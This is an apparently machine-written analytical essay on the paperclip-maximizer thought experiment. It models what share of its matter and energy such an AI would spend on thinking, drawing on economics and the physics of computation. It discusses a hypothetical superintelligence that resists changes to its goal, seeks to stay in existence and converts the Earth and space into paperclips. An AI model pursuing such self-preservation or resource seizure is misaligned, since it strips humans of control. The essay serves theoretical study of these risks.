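# How much of its matter and energy a paperclip maximizer would spend on thinking

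## The paperclip maximizer and what its resources can be spent on

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary artificial intelligence whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a thought experiment about what a very capable machine would do with a goal that people find worthless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and much-cited version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be to manufacture paperclips, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom wrote that a well-meaning team of programmers might build such a machine by mistake, and that it would start turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into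 "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

In a 2014 passage quoted in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), however, Bostrom has the AI convert the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips, rather than into facilities. The two wordings leave open how much of the matter, energy and time would go into the clips, and how much into everything that makes them possible, including the thinking. That split affects how much intelligence a universe run by such a machine would contain. There might be very little if the machine mostly repeated one known method. The computer scientist Venkat Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, instead expects a surprisingly rich world, with science and engineering on a vast scale.

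The thought experiment is now also called the squiggle maximizer. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned the idea on the extropians mailing list. Many people later misread it as being about an AI that people had told to make paperclips, and took the lesson to be that one should be careful what one asks for. Researchers call this an outer alignment failure, in which humans specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. The new name reflects this, since "squiggles" are tiny molecular shapes that resemble paperclips and that nobody would ask an AI to make.

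The way the agent divides its resources doesn't depend on where its goal came from, but it might depend on the size of the object it makes. If each object earns one point, the agent does best by making the smallest object that still counts, and a molecular squiggle needs far less matter than an office paperclip. Here, "paperclip" means whatever object the agent counts.

### The goal, stated exactly

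Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the usual formal statement. The agent's utility function, its measure of how good an outcome is, is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. In symbols,

$$U=\sum_i T_i=\int N(t)\,dt$$

where $T_i$ is the number of seconds for which clip *i* exists and $N(t)$ is the number of clips in existence at time *t*. The two expressions are equal because adding up the lifetimes clip by clip gives the same total as adding up the clips second by second. The agent takes whichever action it expects to give the highest *U*. It does not have to be able to evaluate every possible action. If it has worked out the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips.

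The word "linear" matters because it means that the trillionth paperclip counts for as much as the first. An agent with this goal never has enough, unlike one whose goal is fully met at a million clips. The seconds matter less than one might think. They do give the agent a reason to hurry, since a clip that exists sooner collects more seconds. But suppose that a clip can last for 10<sup>15</sup> years. Making it a billion years late then costs only a millionth of its value. If the future is long enough, counting clip-seconds comes to nearly the same thing as counting clips, and an agent can afford a long period of preparation as far as this term is concerned. (Delay has other costs, such as material that drifts out of reach in the meantime.)

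### Why an agent that cares nothing for thought still thinks

None of this gives any value to intelligence. Thinking is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. A terminal goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style page on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference with plane tickets. Everyone on an airplane has a ticket, but they bought it to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets.

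Some instrumental goals serve almost any terminal goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) made an early case for this, arguing that intelligent systems will find ways to improve themselves much as water finds a way downhill. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis and discussed five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own cognition, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. Each of these will usually help an agent, whether it wants paperclips or decimals of pi.

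A paperclip maximizer that never thought would be stuck with whatever method it had on the first day, perhaps bending steel wire, and nearly everything in the universe would be useless to it. The economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* includes this limit. Paperclips at present need certain metals and equipment, so with fixed technology all other resources sit idle. If the AI puts an amount of resources θ into technology, a total of *r*(θ) resources becomes usable. If it can go on until it has everything there is, a total of *X*, then the best technology is the smallest θ for which *r*(θ) = *X*, because spending more would make no further resources usable.

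That last step holds only because technology in the model does nothing but widen the range of usable material. Thinking can also raise how many paperclips the agent gets from each unit of material it already has. An agent that can reach everything may still have good reason to look for a lighter clip or a process that wastes less energy. Most of the disagreement about the thinking share (the fraction of a resource that goes to thinking) concerns this kind of improvement.

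Bostrom says that the instrumental value of thinking has limits. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the difference between what an agent can expect to achieve with it and without it. This is never negative, and it is zero if the information would not change any decision. But those models assume that knowledge uses no resources. When knowledge takes time, effort, storage or processing, an agent may prefer to have less of it. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

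He also describes a special case in which cognitive enhancement is worth an enormous amount, where an agent with fairly unbounded goals is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape everything that follows. A paperclip maximizer with no rivals fits that description. But it wouldn't necessarily spend most of its resources on thinking, because the amount it should spend depends on how much further thinking would add. A design that multiplies output a thousandfold is extremely valuable even if finding it took a billionth of the available energy.

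The agent doesn't value owning things either. *Instrumental convergence* argues that a paperclip maximizer needs no separate term in its utility function for the resources it holds, and that such a term would get in the way, because the agent might keep resources instead of making them into clips. A paperclip maximizer would keep a computer only as long as the computer will lead to more clips than its matter and energy would yield directly, whereas an agent that valued thinking for its own sake might keep its computers running forever. Similarly, it would leave a working paperclip factory alone at least until the factory had made all the clips it was going to help make.

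### The uses that compete

Omohundro observed that all computation and physical action need space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work, unlike heat at the temperature of its surroundings). A paperclip maximizer can use these resources in roughly five ways.

Cognition is computation that searches for better designs, plans or knowledge. It includes working out how to fuse one element into another, how to build a faster probe, and how thin a paperclip can be while still counting as one. Physical experiments also count as cognition if their purpose is to learn something.

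Routine control is computation that carries out a method already known, such as steering machines, catching errors or scheduling repairs. The same processor can do both control and cognition, so an observer can't tell them apart by looking at the hardware. As a rough test, a computation is control if switching it off would reduce today's output, and cognition if switching it off would only make future methods worse. The distinction matters for how much intelligence there would be, because a universe full of factory controllers could do a lot of computing without much thought.

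Harvesting and transport machinery includes mines, power collectors, spacecraft, and the pipes and cables between them. It might at times be the largest use of resources, but the matter and energy it takes need not grow in proportion to the territory. Bostrom points out that an agent could in principle settle a large part of the observable universe by building and launching one successful von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself. The copies are made of local material, which the agent can reclaim later.

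A maximizer could also use extra resources for defence, such as the backup systems and perimeter defences that Bostrom mentions. How much defence it needs depends on whether it has rivals, and he concedes that nobody fully understands how a superintelligence would reason strategically if it were unsure whether other powerful ones exist. Under the clip-seconds goal, defence also includes looking after existing clips, since a clip that falls into a star stops counting. In the short story *The Last Paperclip*, probes called "herders" stop vast clouds of paperclips from collapsing under their own gravity into planets, stars or black holes. Other probes explore or fight, but most are makers.

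Finally, the maximizer can spend resources on the paperclips themselves. Resources spent on anything that does not become paperclips are overhead.

### What "fraction" can mean

The fraction of its resources that the agent would spend on thinking could mean any of four quantities, and their values can be very different because thinking uses matter, free energy and time in different ways. The agent can take a computer apart after using it and make paperclips from the matter, but it cannot recover the free energy the computer ran on. It can also think and manufacture at the same time, so a year spent on one is not necessarily lost to the other.

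The shares of its time, matter and energy that an agent spends on thinking can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent has an asteroid of one million tonnes, a store of 1,000 units of free energy, and 1,000 years. For the first 900 years it makes no clips. It turns half of the asteroid into computers and thinks, using 200 units of energy to build and run them. In the last 100 years it stops thinking and uses the remaining 800 units to turn everything into paperclips, including the computers, except for ten tonnes of computer that it cannot take apart.

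| Quantity | Share that goes to thinking |
|---|---|
| Matter at the end | 0.001% |
| Matter at one moment (year 500) | 50% |
| Free energy over the whole history | 20% |
| Time | 90% |

All four figures describe the same agent carrying out the same plan. Thinking seems to have taken almost nothing if you look only at the final heap, but in year 500 half of the asteroid was used for thinking.

*The Last Paperclip* has the same structure on a larger scale. At one point, about half of the useful matter in a distant galaxy is paperclips and the other half is copies of a probe. The probes later turn one another into clips, until the last one takes itself apart and only a few atoms escape. That probe had spent most of its early existence in flight and did no thinking during that time. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what a real agent would do, but it shows how a universe could end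 up as almost pure paperclip even if machines once made up half the matter.

The share of free energy is probably the most informative of the four for estimating how much intelligence such a future would contain. The matter left over at the end is almost no guide to how much thinking took place, and a long thinking period might involve a great deal of computing or very little. Even the energy share is an imperfect measure, because some matter is also fuel. A tonne of hydrogen can power a computer or become raw material for clips, and the agent cannot later recover all the matter it uses as fuel.

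### Two positions

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that thinking soon stops being worth the resources it uses. The agent first searches hard for good ways to harvest resources and make clips. As further searching brings smaller gains, it thinks less and produces more, repeating the best method it knows. On this view, the agent does nearly all its worthwhile thinking early and uses most of its free energy for harvesting and production.

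The opposing view is that a better method is always worth looking for, however good the current one is, so the search continues as long as there is anything left to convert. This is compatible with a final heap made almost entirely of paperclips, since the agent can dismantle its computers last. The claim is that a substantial share of the agent's energy and time would go to thinking throughout its history, and that this share would not fall to very little after an early burst of research.

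## The marginal rule that sets the thinking budget

Yudkowsky and his opponents agree on what the agent wants but disagree on how fast the gains from further thinking shrink. For any estimate of that rate, an old rule from economics gives the share of its budget the agent should spend on thinking. The agent should keep moving resources to whichever use would gain most from a little more of them, until no move helps.

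### Omohundro's resource balance principle

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, called this the resource balance principle and explained it with the human body. A bigger heart pumps better and bigger lungs breathe better, but the two must share a limited space. If a little extra space would do more good in the heart, a designer should take it from the lungs. In the best design, a little extra space would add the same expected utility (the goodness of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) in either organ.

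Omohundro thought that any system able to redesign itself would eventually follow this rule, since it could do better with the same resources by correcting any imbalance. In the abstract of his accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he calls it "a universal principle" for both physical and computational resources.

He gave the derivation a month later, in a talk at Stanford. A program can usually run faster if it is allowed to be larger. It can store answers that it would otherwise have to recompute, and in the extreme case it becomes one huge lookup table. Each further kilobyte helps less than the one before. Now suppose, as Omohundro (2007) does in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, that two programs share a fixed space *S* and that the aim is to make their total running time as short as possible. If the first program gets $s_1$ and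 the second gets $s_2=S-s_1$, the total is $T_1(s_1)+T_2(s_2)$. It is smallest when

$$T_1'(s_1)=T_2'(s_2)$$

which means that a little more space would speed up both programs equally. Omohundro compared this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressure is the same on both sides.

The same argument applies to how a system splits resources between memory chips and processors, how much effort it puts into proving each theorem, and which memories it keeps. A system that once met a tiger should store what it learned in full detail, because the lesson might save its life. It should compress less useful memories and forget experiences that will never recur.

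Thinking also uses resources, and Omohundro applied the rule to it. A system has to divide its time between running its code and working out how best to run it. He argued that this doesn't lead to an infinite regress of thinking about how much to think, because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further. He also described a general algorithm, devised by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter in 2002, that alternates between running the best method it has and searching for a proof that another method is better. On Omohundro's account, almost all of the running time goes to the best method.

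The rule is about the last unit of each resource, which can be worth very little even when the resource as a whole is indispensable. A person would die without lungs, but that doesn't mean people should have bigger lungs. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer could owe nearly all of its paperclips to thinking and still have no reason to think more.

### The simplest model

Suppose that the agent has an endowment of *N* units, each of which it could turn into paperclips. It spends *n* of them on thinking. The other *N* − *n* become paperclips, at a yield of *e*(*n*) clips per unit, which rises as the agent thinks more. The total number of clips is

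$$P(n)=(N-n)\,e(n)$$

If the agent moves one more unit from making to thinking, it loses the *e*(*n*) clips which that unit would have become. In return, each remaining unit yields slightly more, by *e*′(*n*) clips, and there are *N* − *n* of those units. The agent should keep moving units across until the gain equals the loss:

$$(N-n)\,e'(n)=e(n)$$

A large endowment justifies a lot of thinking because of the factor *N* − *n* on the left. The agent has to find an improvement only once, and can then apply it to everything it has left. For an agent with 1,000 units, a design that raises the yield by 1 percent is worth just under 10 units of thinking. For an agent with 10<sup>50</sup> units, the same design is worth just under 10<sup>48</sup>.

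The share depends on the elasticity of yield, ε, which is the percentage rise in yield from one percent more thinking. In symbols, ε = *n* *e*′(*n*)/*e*(*n*). Putting this into the condition above gives *n*/(*N* − *n*) = ε, so the agent spends ε units on thinking for every unit that it makes into clips. As a share of the whole endowment, that is

$$\frac{n}{N}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

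If one percent more thinking raises the yield by one percent, then ε = 1 and the agent should spend half of its endowment on thinking. If it raises the yield by half a percent, the share is a third. The size of the endowment doesn't appear in the formula, but it can still affect the share, because ε is the elasticity at the point where the agent stops thinking, and an agent with a larger endowment thinks more before stopping.

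The formula also follows from a more general theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, Qian (2026) considers an agent that divides a budget among several uses, where the total value is a weighted sum of the logarithms of what it spends on each. The best share for each use is proportional to its weight. When the yield is *n*<sup>ε</sup>, the logarithm of the paperclip total is ln(*N* − *n*) + ε ln *n*. Making has a weight of 1 and thinking has a weight of ε, so thinking gets ε/(1 + ε) of the budget. Qian derives the logarithms by assuming that no scale of resources is special, which amounts to assuming that ε never changes. The theory therefore supports the formula for a constant ε, but it can't show that ε is constant. Qian notes that the theory doesn't cover goals that can be satisfied.

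### Three yield curves

The formula's answer depends heavily on the shape of the yield curve. Suppose the endowment is 10<sup>50</sup> units, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

Suppose first that the yield grows as *n*<sup>0.1</sup>, so that ten times as much thinking always raises it by about 26 percent. The elasticity is then 0.1 at every *n*, and the share spent on thinking is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent.

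If the yield grows as ln *n* instead, ten times as much thinking adds the same number of clips per unit each time, which is a shrinking percentage of the current yield. The slope is 1/*n*, so ε = 1/ln *n*, and the best *n* satisfies *n*(1 + ln *n*) = *N*. This gives ln *n* ≈ 110.4, so thinking's share is 1/111.4, or 0.9 percent.

Finally, suppose the yield approaches a ceiling as 1 − 1/*n*. Its slope is 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, and the condition simplifies to *n*<sup>2</sup> = *N*, so the agent should spend 10<sup>25</sup> units, a share of 10<sup>−25</sup>. If the units are atoms of the Earth, that is about half a kilogram.

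| Endowment *N* | Yield grows as *n*<sup>0.1</sup> | Yield grows as ln *n* | Yield is 1 − 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 9.1% | 2.3% | 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| 10<sup>50</sup> | 9.1% | 0.90% | 10<sup>−25</sup> |
| 10<sup>100</sup> | 9.1% | 0.44% | 10<sup>−50</sup> |

On all three curves, more thinking always raises the yield. But on the logarithmic and ceiling curves, the share of resources spent on thinking falls towards zero as the endowment grows. So the fact that more thinking always helps doesn't mean it takes a substantial share. For that, ε must stay well above zero even after an enormous amount of thinking.

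The ceiling curve also shows how much the average return on thinking can differ from the return on the last unit. The agent spends 10<sup>25</sup> units on thinking and ends up with about 10<sup>50</sup> clips, an average of 10<sup>25</sup> clips per unit of thought, but the last unit adds one clip.

A small share can still support a lot of thinking. On the logarithmic curve, 0.9 percent of the Earth is about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> kilograms, more than half the mass of the Moon. As the endowment grows, the share falls but the total amount of thinking rises.

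The figure of 10<sup>−25</sup> depends on the assumption that the design problem is very easy, with two atoms' worth of thinking enough to get half of the maximum yield. A more general yield curve is 1 − *a*/*n*, where *a* measures how hard the problem is. The best share is then $\sqrt{a/N}$, which is 10<sup>−10</sup> if *a* is 10<sup>30</sup> and 1 percent if *a* is 10<sup>46</sup>. The best share under the logarithmic curve also depends on difficulty, but much less. Making the problem 10<sup>30</sup> times harder has the same effect as making the endowment 10<sup>30</sup> times smaller, which raises the share from 0.9 to 2.3 percent.

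The best share also depends on how fast the yield approaches its ceiling. If the shortfall shrinks as 1/*n*<sup>0.1</sup> rather than 1/*n*, the best share is about 4 parts in a million. If it shrinks only as 1/ln *n*, the share is around 0.01 percent. So a ceiling makes the share small, but the share can still vary by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

An agent that uses the wrong share of its endowment for thinking may not lose much. On the logarithmic curve, an agent that stopped after 10<sup>40</sup> units, a ten-billionth of its endowment, would still make 84 percent as many clips as one that used the best amount. A maximizer would keep thinking, because the missing 16 percent is far more than the extra thinking would use up. The thinking share is therefore much harder to predict than the number of paperclips, since two agents with slightly different estimates of the same curve could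 make almost equal numbers of clips while using very different amounts on thought.

### Where the curves might come from

One way to get a yield curve is to model invention as random search. Suppose each unit of thinking lets the agent test one random design, and the agent always keeps the best one so far. The yield after *n* tests is then the best of *n* draws from some probability distribution, and how fast it grows depends on how rare very good designs are.

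If quality is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the best of *n* draws is on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the maximum, which is almost exactly the ceiling curve. If there is no maximum, but each equal step up in quality makes designs rarer by a fixed factor, the best draw grows as ln *n*. The power curve requires a Pareto distribution, in which a fixed *percentage* improvement makes designs rarer by a fixed factor. For the best draw to grow as *n*<sup>0.1</sup>, designs ten times better have to be ten billion times rarer.

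Economists use the same picture to explain growth. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) proves a theorem that links the best of many draws to the number of draws and the shape of the distribution's tail. In a 2022 revision, he credits Kortum (1997) with the idea of treating inventions as draws and with the argument that growth needs a Pareto distribution. Jones shows that thin-tailed distributions, where very good designs are extremely rare, can also produce exponential growth if the number of draws grows combinatorially.

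New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and each new ingredient doubles the number of possible combinations. If each ingredient took the same amount of resources to find and testing combinations took none, the number of draws would grow exponentially with *n*. The yield, which depends on the logarithm of the number of draws, would then be proportional to *n*. That gives an elasticity of 1, so half of the endowment would go to thinking.

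But testing combinations takes resources. If every test uses some minimum amount, the number of tests can't grow faster than the resources spent on them, and the curve is logarithmic again. A clever designer doesn't test at random, though, and can often rule out a trillion combinations with one argument. Much of the disagreement over the thinking share is about how far understanding can replace testing, which a model of random draws can't settle.

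### Why physics suggests a ceiling

Thinking cannot create more matter to make paperclips from. If there is a smallest object that the agent counts as a paperclip, there is a maximum number of clips per kilogram. An office paperclip weighs about a gram, so today's yield is about 1,000 clips per kilogram. If the agent would accept a clip of 1,000 carbon atoms, the maximum is about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Better design could then raise the yield by a factor of about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, after which more thinking could not raise it further.

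The speed of light limits how much matter an agent can reach. It could reach more before the matter drifts away by thinking of better ways to travel, but the gains from this thinking are limited too. If its probes already move at 99 percent of the speed of light, even a perfect engine would extend their range by only 1 percent and the volume they can reach by about 3 percent.

But a ceiling makes the share tiny only if the agent gets close to it. On the *n*<sup>0.1</sup> curve, an agent with 10<sup>50</sup> units would raise its yield by a factor of about 79,000, far below the ceiling of 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>. It would run out of resources long before it ran out of improvements, so it would spend 9 percent on thinking, as if there were no ceiling.

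So the argument for a tiny share also needs the premise that the agent can find a nearly perfect design using a small part of what it has. This is plausible because the difficulty of designing a good paperclip doesn't grow with the number of paperclips. A method that works for one asteroid will mostly work for a galaxy. If 10<sup>40</sup> units of thinking are enough to reach the ceiling, an agent with 10<sup>50</sup> units would spend a ten-billionth of them on thinking, and an agent with more would spend an even smaller share.

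The ceiling argument could fail in several ways. The known laws of physics might be wrong or incomplete, and there might be a way to make new matter or travel faster than light. The agent's goal might set no minimum size for a clip, or it might count simulated clips. The goal might also reward how long clips last, as in Yudkowsky's formula. Yield would then mean clip-seconds per unit, and learning to preserve clips longer could keep raising it after the number of clips has stopped growing.

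Free energy is another possible exception. Omohundro argued at Stanford that a system which places atoms precisely could recover energy as each bond forms, much as regenerative braking does in a car, and that there is in principle no lower limit to how little heat it takes to build something. If so, there is no obvious ceiling on the number of clips per unit of free energy. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology researcher in the audience, objected when Omohundro went on to describe a desktop manufacturing machine. He said that it could make only a limited class of things, "and certainly not reversibly". Even if Omohundro is right in principle, saving energy produces more clips only if the agent would otherwise run out of energy before it ran out of matter. (Pricing the two resources separately can therefore change the share.)

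### What economists estimate for a real economy

A country must similarly choose how many of its workers and machines to use for making things and how many to use for research that will raise later output. Economists have tried to estimate the best split.

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, built a growth model and asked what share of output a planner should spend on research and development (R&D) in the long run. Their answer, slightly rearranged, is

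$$s=\frac{\lambda\sigma g_A}{r-g_Y+(1-\phi)\,g_A}$$

Here σ is the percentage rise in output from one percent more knowledge, so it resembles ε. λ is between 0 and 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. φ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the search for more. *g<sub>A</sub>* and *g<sub>Y</sub>* are the growth rates of knowledge and output, and *r* is the real interest rate.

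In Jones and Williams's typical calibration, with a 7 percent interest rate, σ was about 0.2. The best research share was 6.5 percent if duplication was severe (λ = 0.25) and 17 percent if there was none (λ = 1). The market in the model spent 6.6 percent, so it usually spent too little. Measured spending by industry was much lower, averaging 2.2 percent of private business output between 1957 and 1997, though Jones and Williams think official statistics miss a good deal of research.

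*Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, an earlier paper by Jones and Williams (1997), reached a similar conclusion from the estimated returns to R&D. By the resource balance principle, a planner should raise research spending until its return falls to the real interest rate, which is what society can earn elsewhere. The paper uses a cautious estimate of the return, about 30 percent, and an interest rate of 7 percent. In its model the return to research is roughly inversely proportional to the share of output spent on it, so the best share is about four times the actual one. The abstract of the version published in 1998 gives a wider range, "at least two to four times", which would be about 4 to 9 percent of output, starting from the measured 2.2 percent.

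These figures depend heavily on impatience. An economy with a high interest rate gives less weight to the future output that research would bring, whereas a paperclip maximizer with billions of years ahead has little reason to discount. If *r* falls to the growth rate of output, the formula reduces to λσ/(1 − φ), the long-run elasticity of output with respect to research. In the 1999 calibration this elasticity is 0.36 whatever the value of λ, because it equals the ratio of productivity growth (1.25 percent a year) to growth in R&D spending (3.47 percent). A planner with no net discounting would therefore spend 36 percent of output on research. The share is ε rather than ε/(1 + ε) because the economy pays for research out of output that earlier research has raised. With an elasticity of 0.36, the paperclip formula gives a thinking share of 26 percent.

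That would be a very large share, but the elasticity was estimated from half a century in which no industry was anywhere near the physical limits of what it made, and from an economy with demand for many different things. In the Jones and Williams model, research raises output by inventing new kinds of capital goods, and there is always another kind to invent. A paperclip maximizer has one product, and variety is useful to it only where it helps to make more clips. An agent that starts with human technology might well begin with a similar ε, while good ideas are still plentiful, but we can't infer from the estimate whether ε would still be 0.36 after 10<sup>30</sup> times as much research.

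More recently, *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, by Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) and Summers, used a different method to estimate what society gets back from its spending on innovation. The method divides the value of economic growth by the cost of the R&D and investment that produced it, after adjusting for the fact that costs come earlier than benefits, as Matt Clancy explains in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*. The resulting *average* return can show that research as a whole was worth its cost, but the thinking share depends on the return to the next unit of thinking. On the ceiling curve above, the average return to thinking was 10<sup>25</sup> times the return to the last unit. The elasticity connects the two because it equals the marginal gain in yield divided by the average gain.

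Clancy also says that spending a constant share of GDP on R&D and investment has produced very roughly constant exponential growth for decades. This is some evidence that returns haven't collapsed so far, but research budgets grew with GDP, so each further percentage point of growth took more research than the last.

### What the model leaves out

The simple model has only one resource, and thinking uses it up. But the agent can recycle its computers, so the share of matter it finally gives up may be much smaller than the formula implies.

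The model also omits time. It assumes that the agent leaves its raw material untouched until it has finished thinking, so that every clip benefits from the final design. An agent that makes clips while it thinks would make the early ones by a worse method. But the agent loses resources while it waits, because stars burn fuel and distant galaxies drift out of reach. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that an efficiency improvement uses resources once and brings benefits for the lifetime of the system, so the agent gains more by making it sooner. This favours thinking early, but it doesn't determine how much thinking the agent should do in total.

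The smooth curves are also an idealization. Real improvements often arrive in jumps, and an agent might learn nothing useful for a long time before a breakthrough. The condition for the best *n* can then hold at several points, which the agent has to compare. It is easier to work out the most it should spend on the next breakthrough. A discovery that multiplies the yield by *g* justifies spending up to a fraction 1 − 1/*g* of the remaining endowment on thinking. A doubling, for example, justifies spending up to half of what remains.

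Finally, the agent in the model knows the yield curve in advance, while a real agent would have to guess it. Under a linear goal, only the expected yield matters. A 1 percent chance of doubling the yield is then worth as much as a certain gain of 1 percent, so the agent would spend up to just under 1 percent of its remaining endowment for that chance. A one-in-a-million chance of multiplying the yield by a million is worth about as much as a certain doubling, so the agent would spend up to about half. By this calculation, an agent that was almost sure it had reached the ceiling could still spend a great deal on checking whether it was wrong.

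## What thinking costs in matter, energy and risk

The formula for the thinking share measures thinking by the number of paperclips the agent gives up to do it, but computers run on energy and a paperclip is almost entirely matter. How many clips the agent gives up therefore depends on whether it could have turned the same energy into clips, and mostly it couldn't.

### The least energy that computing can use

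In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer has to give off a minimum amount of heat each time it deletes a bit, a single 0 or 1. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) illustrates the reason with a sum. A computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the answer can no longer tell whether it started from 2 + 2 or from 1 + 3. It has lost information, and the loss has to show up as disorder somewhere else, in the form of heat. The minimum is

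$$E=k_BT\ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.87 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. One joule then pays for 3.48 × 10<sup>20</sup> deletions, which is also the figure in Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

The minimum falls in proportion to the temperature, so a computer at 30 kelvin could use a tenth as much energy as one at room temperature. A refrigerator doesn't help, because pumping the heat back up to room temperature takes at least as much energy as the computer saves. The agent needs surroundings that are already cold, such as deep space, which gets colder as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic have suggested that a civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would lie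 dormant until a much later era. They estimate that waiting could increase the amount of computation by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>, though the civilization would have to keep its energy store intact until then.

Cold computing also needs a lot of hardware. A surface at 30 kelvin radiates a ten-thousandth as much heat as the same surface at 300 kelvin. A computer at 30 kelvin produces a tenth of the heat for the same work, so it needs a thousand times the radiator area to run at the same speed.

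Landauer's limit applies only to deletion. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett pointed out that a computer can run a calculation forwards, store the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to return the rest of its memory to its starting state. This method, called reversible computing, avoids the limit because it deletes nothing, but in its simplest form it takes twice as long. An agent would still have to delete some information, since a computer that corrects random errors has to erase its record of them.

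Reversible computers still give off some heat from moving electric charge, but they give off less the more slowly they run. According to Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, the energy these circuits use per operation falls roughly in proportion to their speed. An agent could therefore do the same thinking in the same time with about half the energy by running twice as many processors at half the speed. It could keep saving energy by using more matter for processors until they ran so slowly that leaking current wasted more energy than the lower speed saved.

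Present chips are far from all of these limits. Thornton puts the energy of one switching event in CMOS, the standard chip technology, at about a million times Landauer's minimum. *Metastable Dynamical Computing with Energy Landscapes* (2026) gives a smaller gap, with devices producing about 10,000 times the necessary heat. The gap is larger for a complete arithmetic operation, which involves many switches and a lot of data movement. According to *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025), the latest Nvidia chips use about 10<sup>−11</sup> joules per operation on 32-bit numbers, compared with a simple theoretical minimum of 10<sup>−19</sup>.

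Conventional chips probably can't close most of this gap. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that they could become about 200 times more efficient than the processors of the time. Their estimate leaves out reversible designs. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, proposed one that computes with electron spins and could in theory use less energy per logic gate than Landauer's minimum. So far it is a proposal with assumed figures for energy loss, but given a few thousand years, a superintelligence would presumably do better than the chips of 2026.

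### A one-gram paperclip made from hydrogen

Most ordinary matter in the universe is hydrogen, which isn't much use for paperclips. Suppose that the agent fuses it into iron. Fifty-six hydrogen atoms have a mass of 56.438 atomic mass units, and one atom of iron-56 has a mass of 55.935. The difference, 0.9 percent of the hydrogen, leaves as energy. A one-gram clip therefore takes 1.009 grams of hydrogen and releases

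$$E=mc^2\approx(9\times10^{-6}\ \text{kg})\times(3\times10^{8}\ \text{m/s})^2\approx 8\times10^{11}\ \text{J}$$

At Landauer's minimum for room temperature, that is enough to delete about 2.8 × 10<sup>32</sup> bits.

The yield looks reasonable compared with that of the fusion reaction engineers usually consider, between deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts that reaction's yield at 0.375 percent of the fuel's mass. It is lower because the fuel starts out partly fused and the reaction stops at helium.

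Two corrections lower the total slightly. Thirty of the fifty-six protons have to become neutrons, and each conversion releases a neutrino, a particle that passes through almost anything. Neutrinos carry off about 2 percent of the energy in the Sun and far more in the cores of massive stars. About a quarter of the raw material is also helium, which has already released most of its fusion energy. The natural mixture therefore yields about 0.7 percent of its mass as energy.

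The table below converts the energy from one clip into thinking time, using Sharma's rough figure of 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second for a human brain. That figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it serves only as a point of comparison.

| Computer | Operations per joule | Thinking time of one human brain |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026, in typical use | 10<sup>12</sup> | 2.6 years |
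| Human brain, at 20 watts | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1,300 years |
| Landauer's minimum at room temperature | 10<sup>19</sup> | 26 million years |

So a maximizer making a billion tonnes of clips would get enough energy as a by-product for 10<sup>15</sup> times as much thinking as the table shows. Using this energy takes no extra matter, because the hydrogen loses the same 0.9 percent of its mass whether or not anyone uses the heat.

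### Why the spare energy can't become more clips

The agent would gain very little by turning the 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> joules back into iron. That energy is equivalent to nine milligrams of mass, so even a perfect converter would add only 0.9 percent to the clip. Known processes also create matter together with an equal amount of antimatter, and the two turn back into energy if they meet. An agent that counted antimatter paperclips could use both halves if it kept them apart.

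Making clips uses some energy. Lifting a gram of raw material off the surface of the Sun takes about 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> joules, and lifting a gram off Mercury takes about 9,000. Armstrong and Sandberg put the energy of chemical bonds at less than a million joules per mole, which for iron is at most 18,000 joules per gram. Together these come to less than a thousandth of the energy that fusion would release. Running the fusion plant might take much more, and nobody has ever fused hydrogen into iron, as stars and supernovae do, so the surplus is uncertain.

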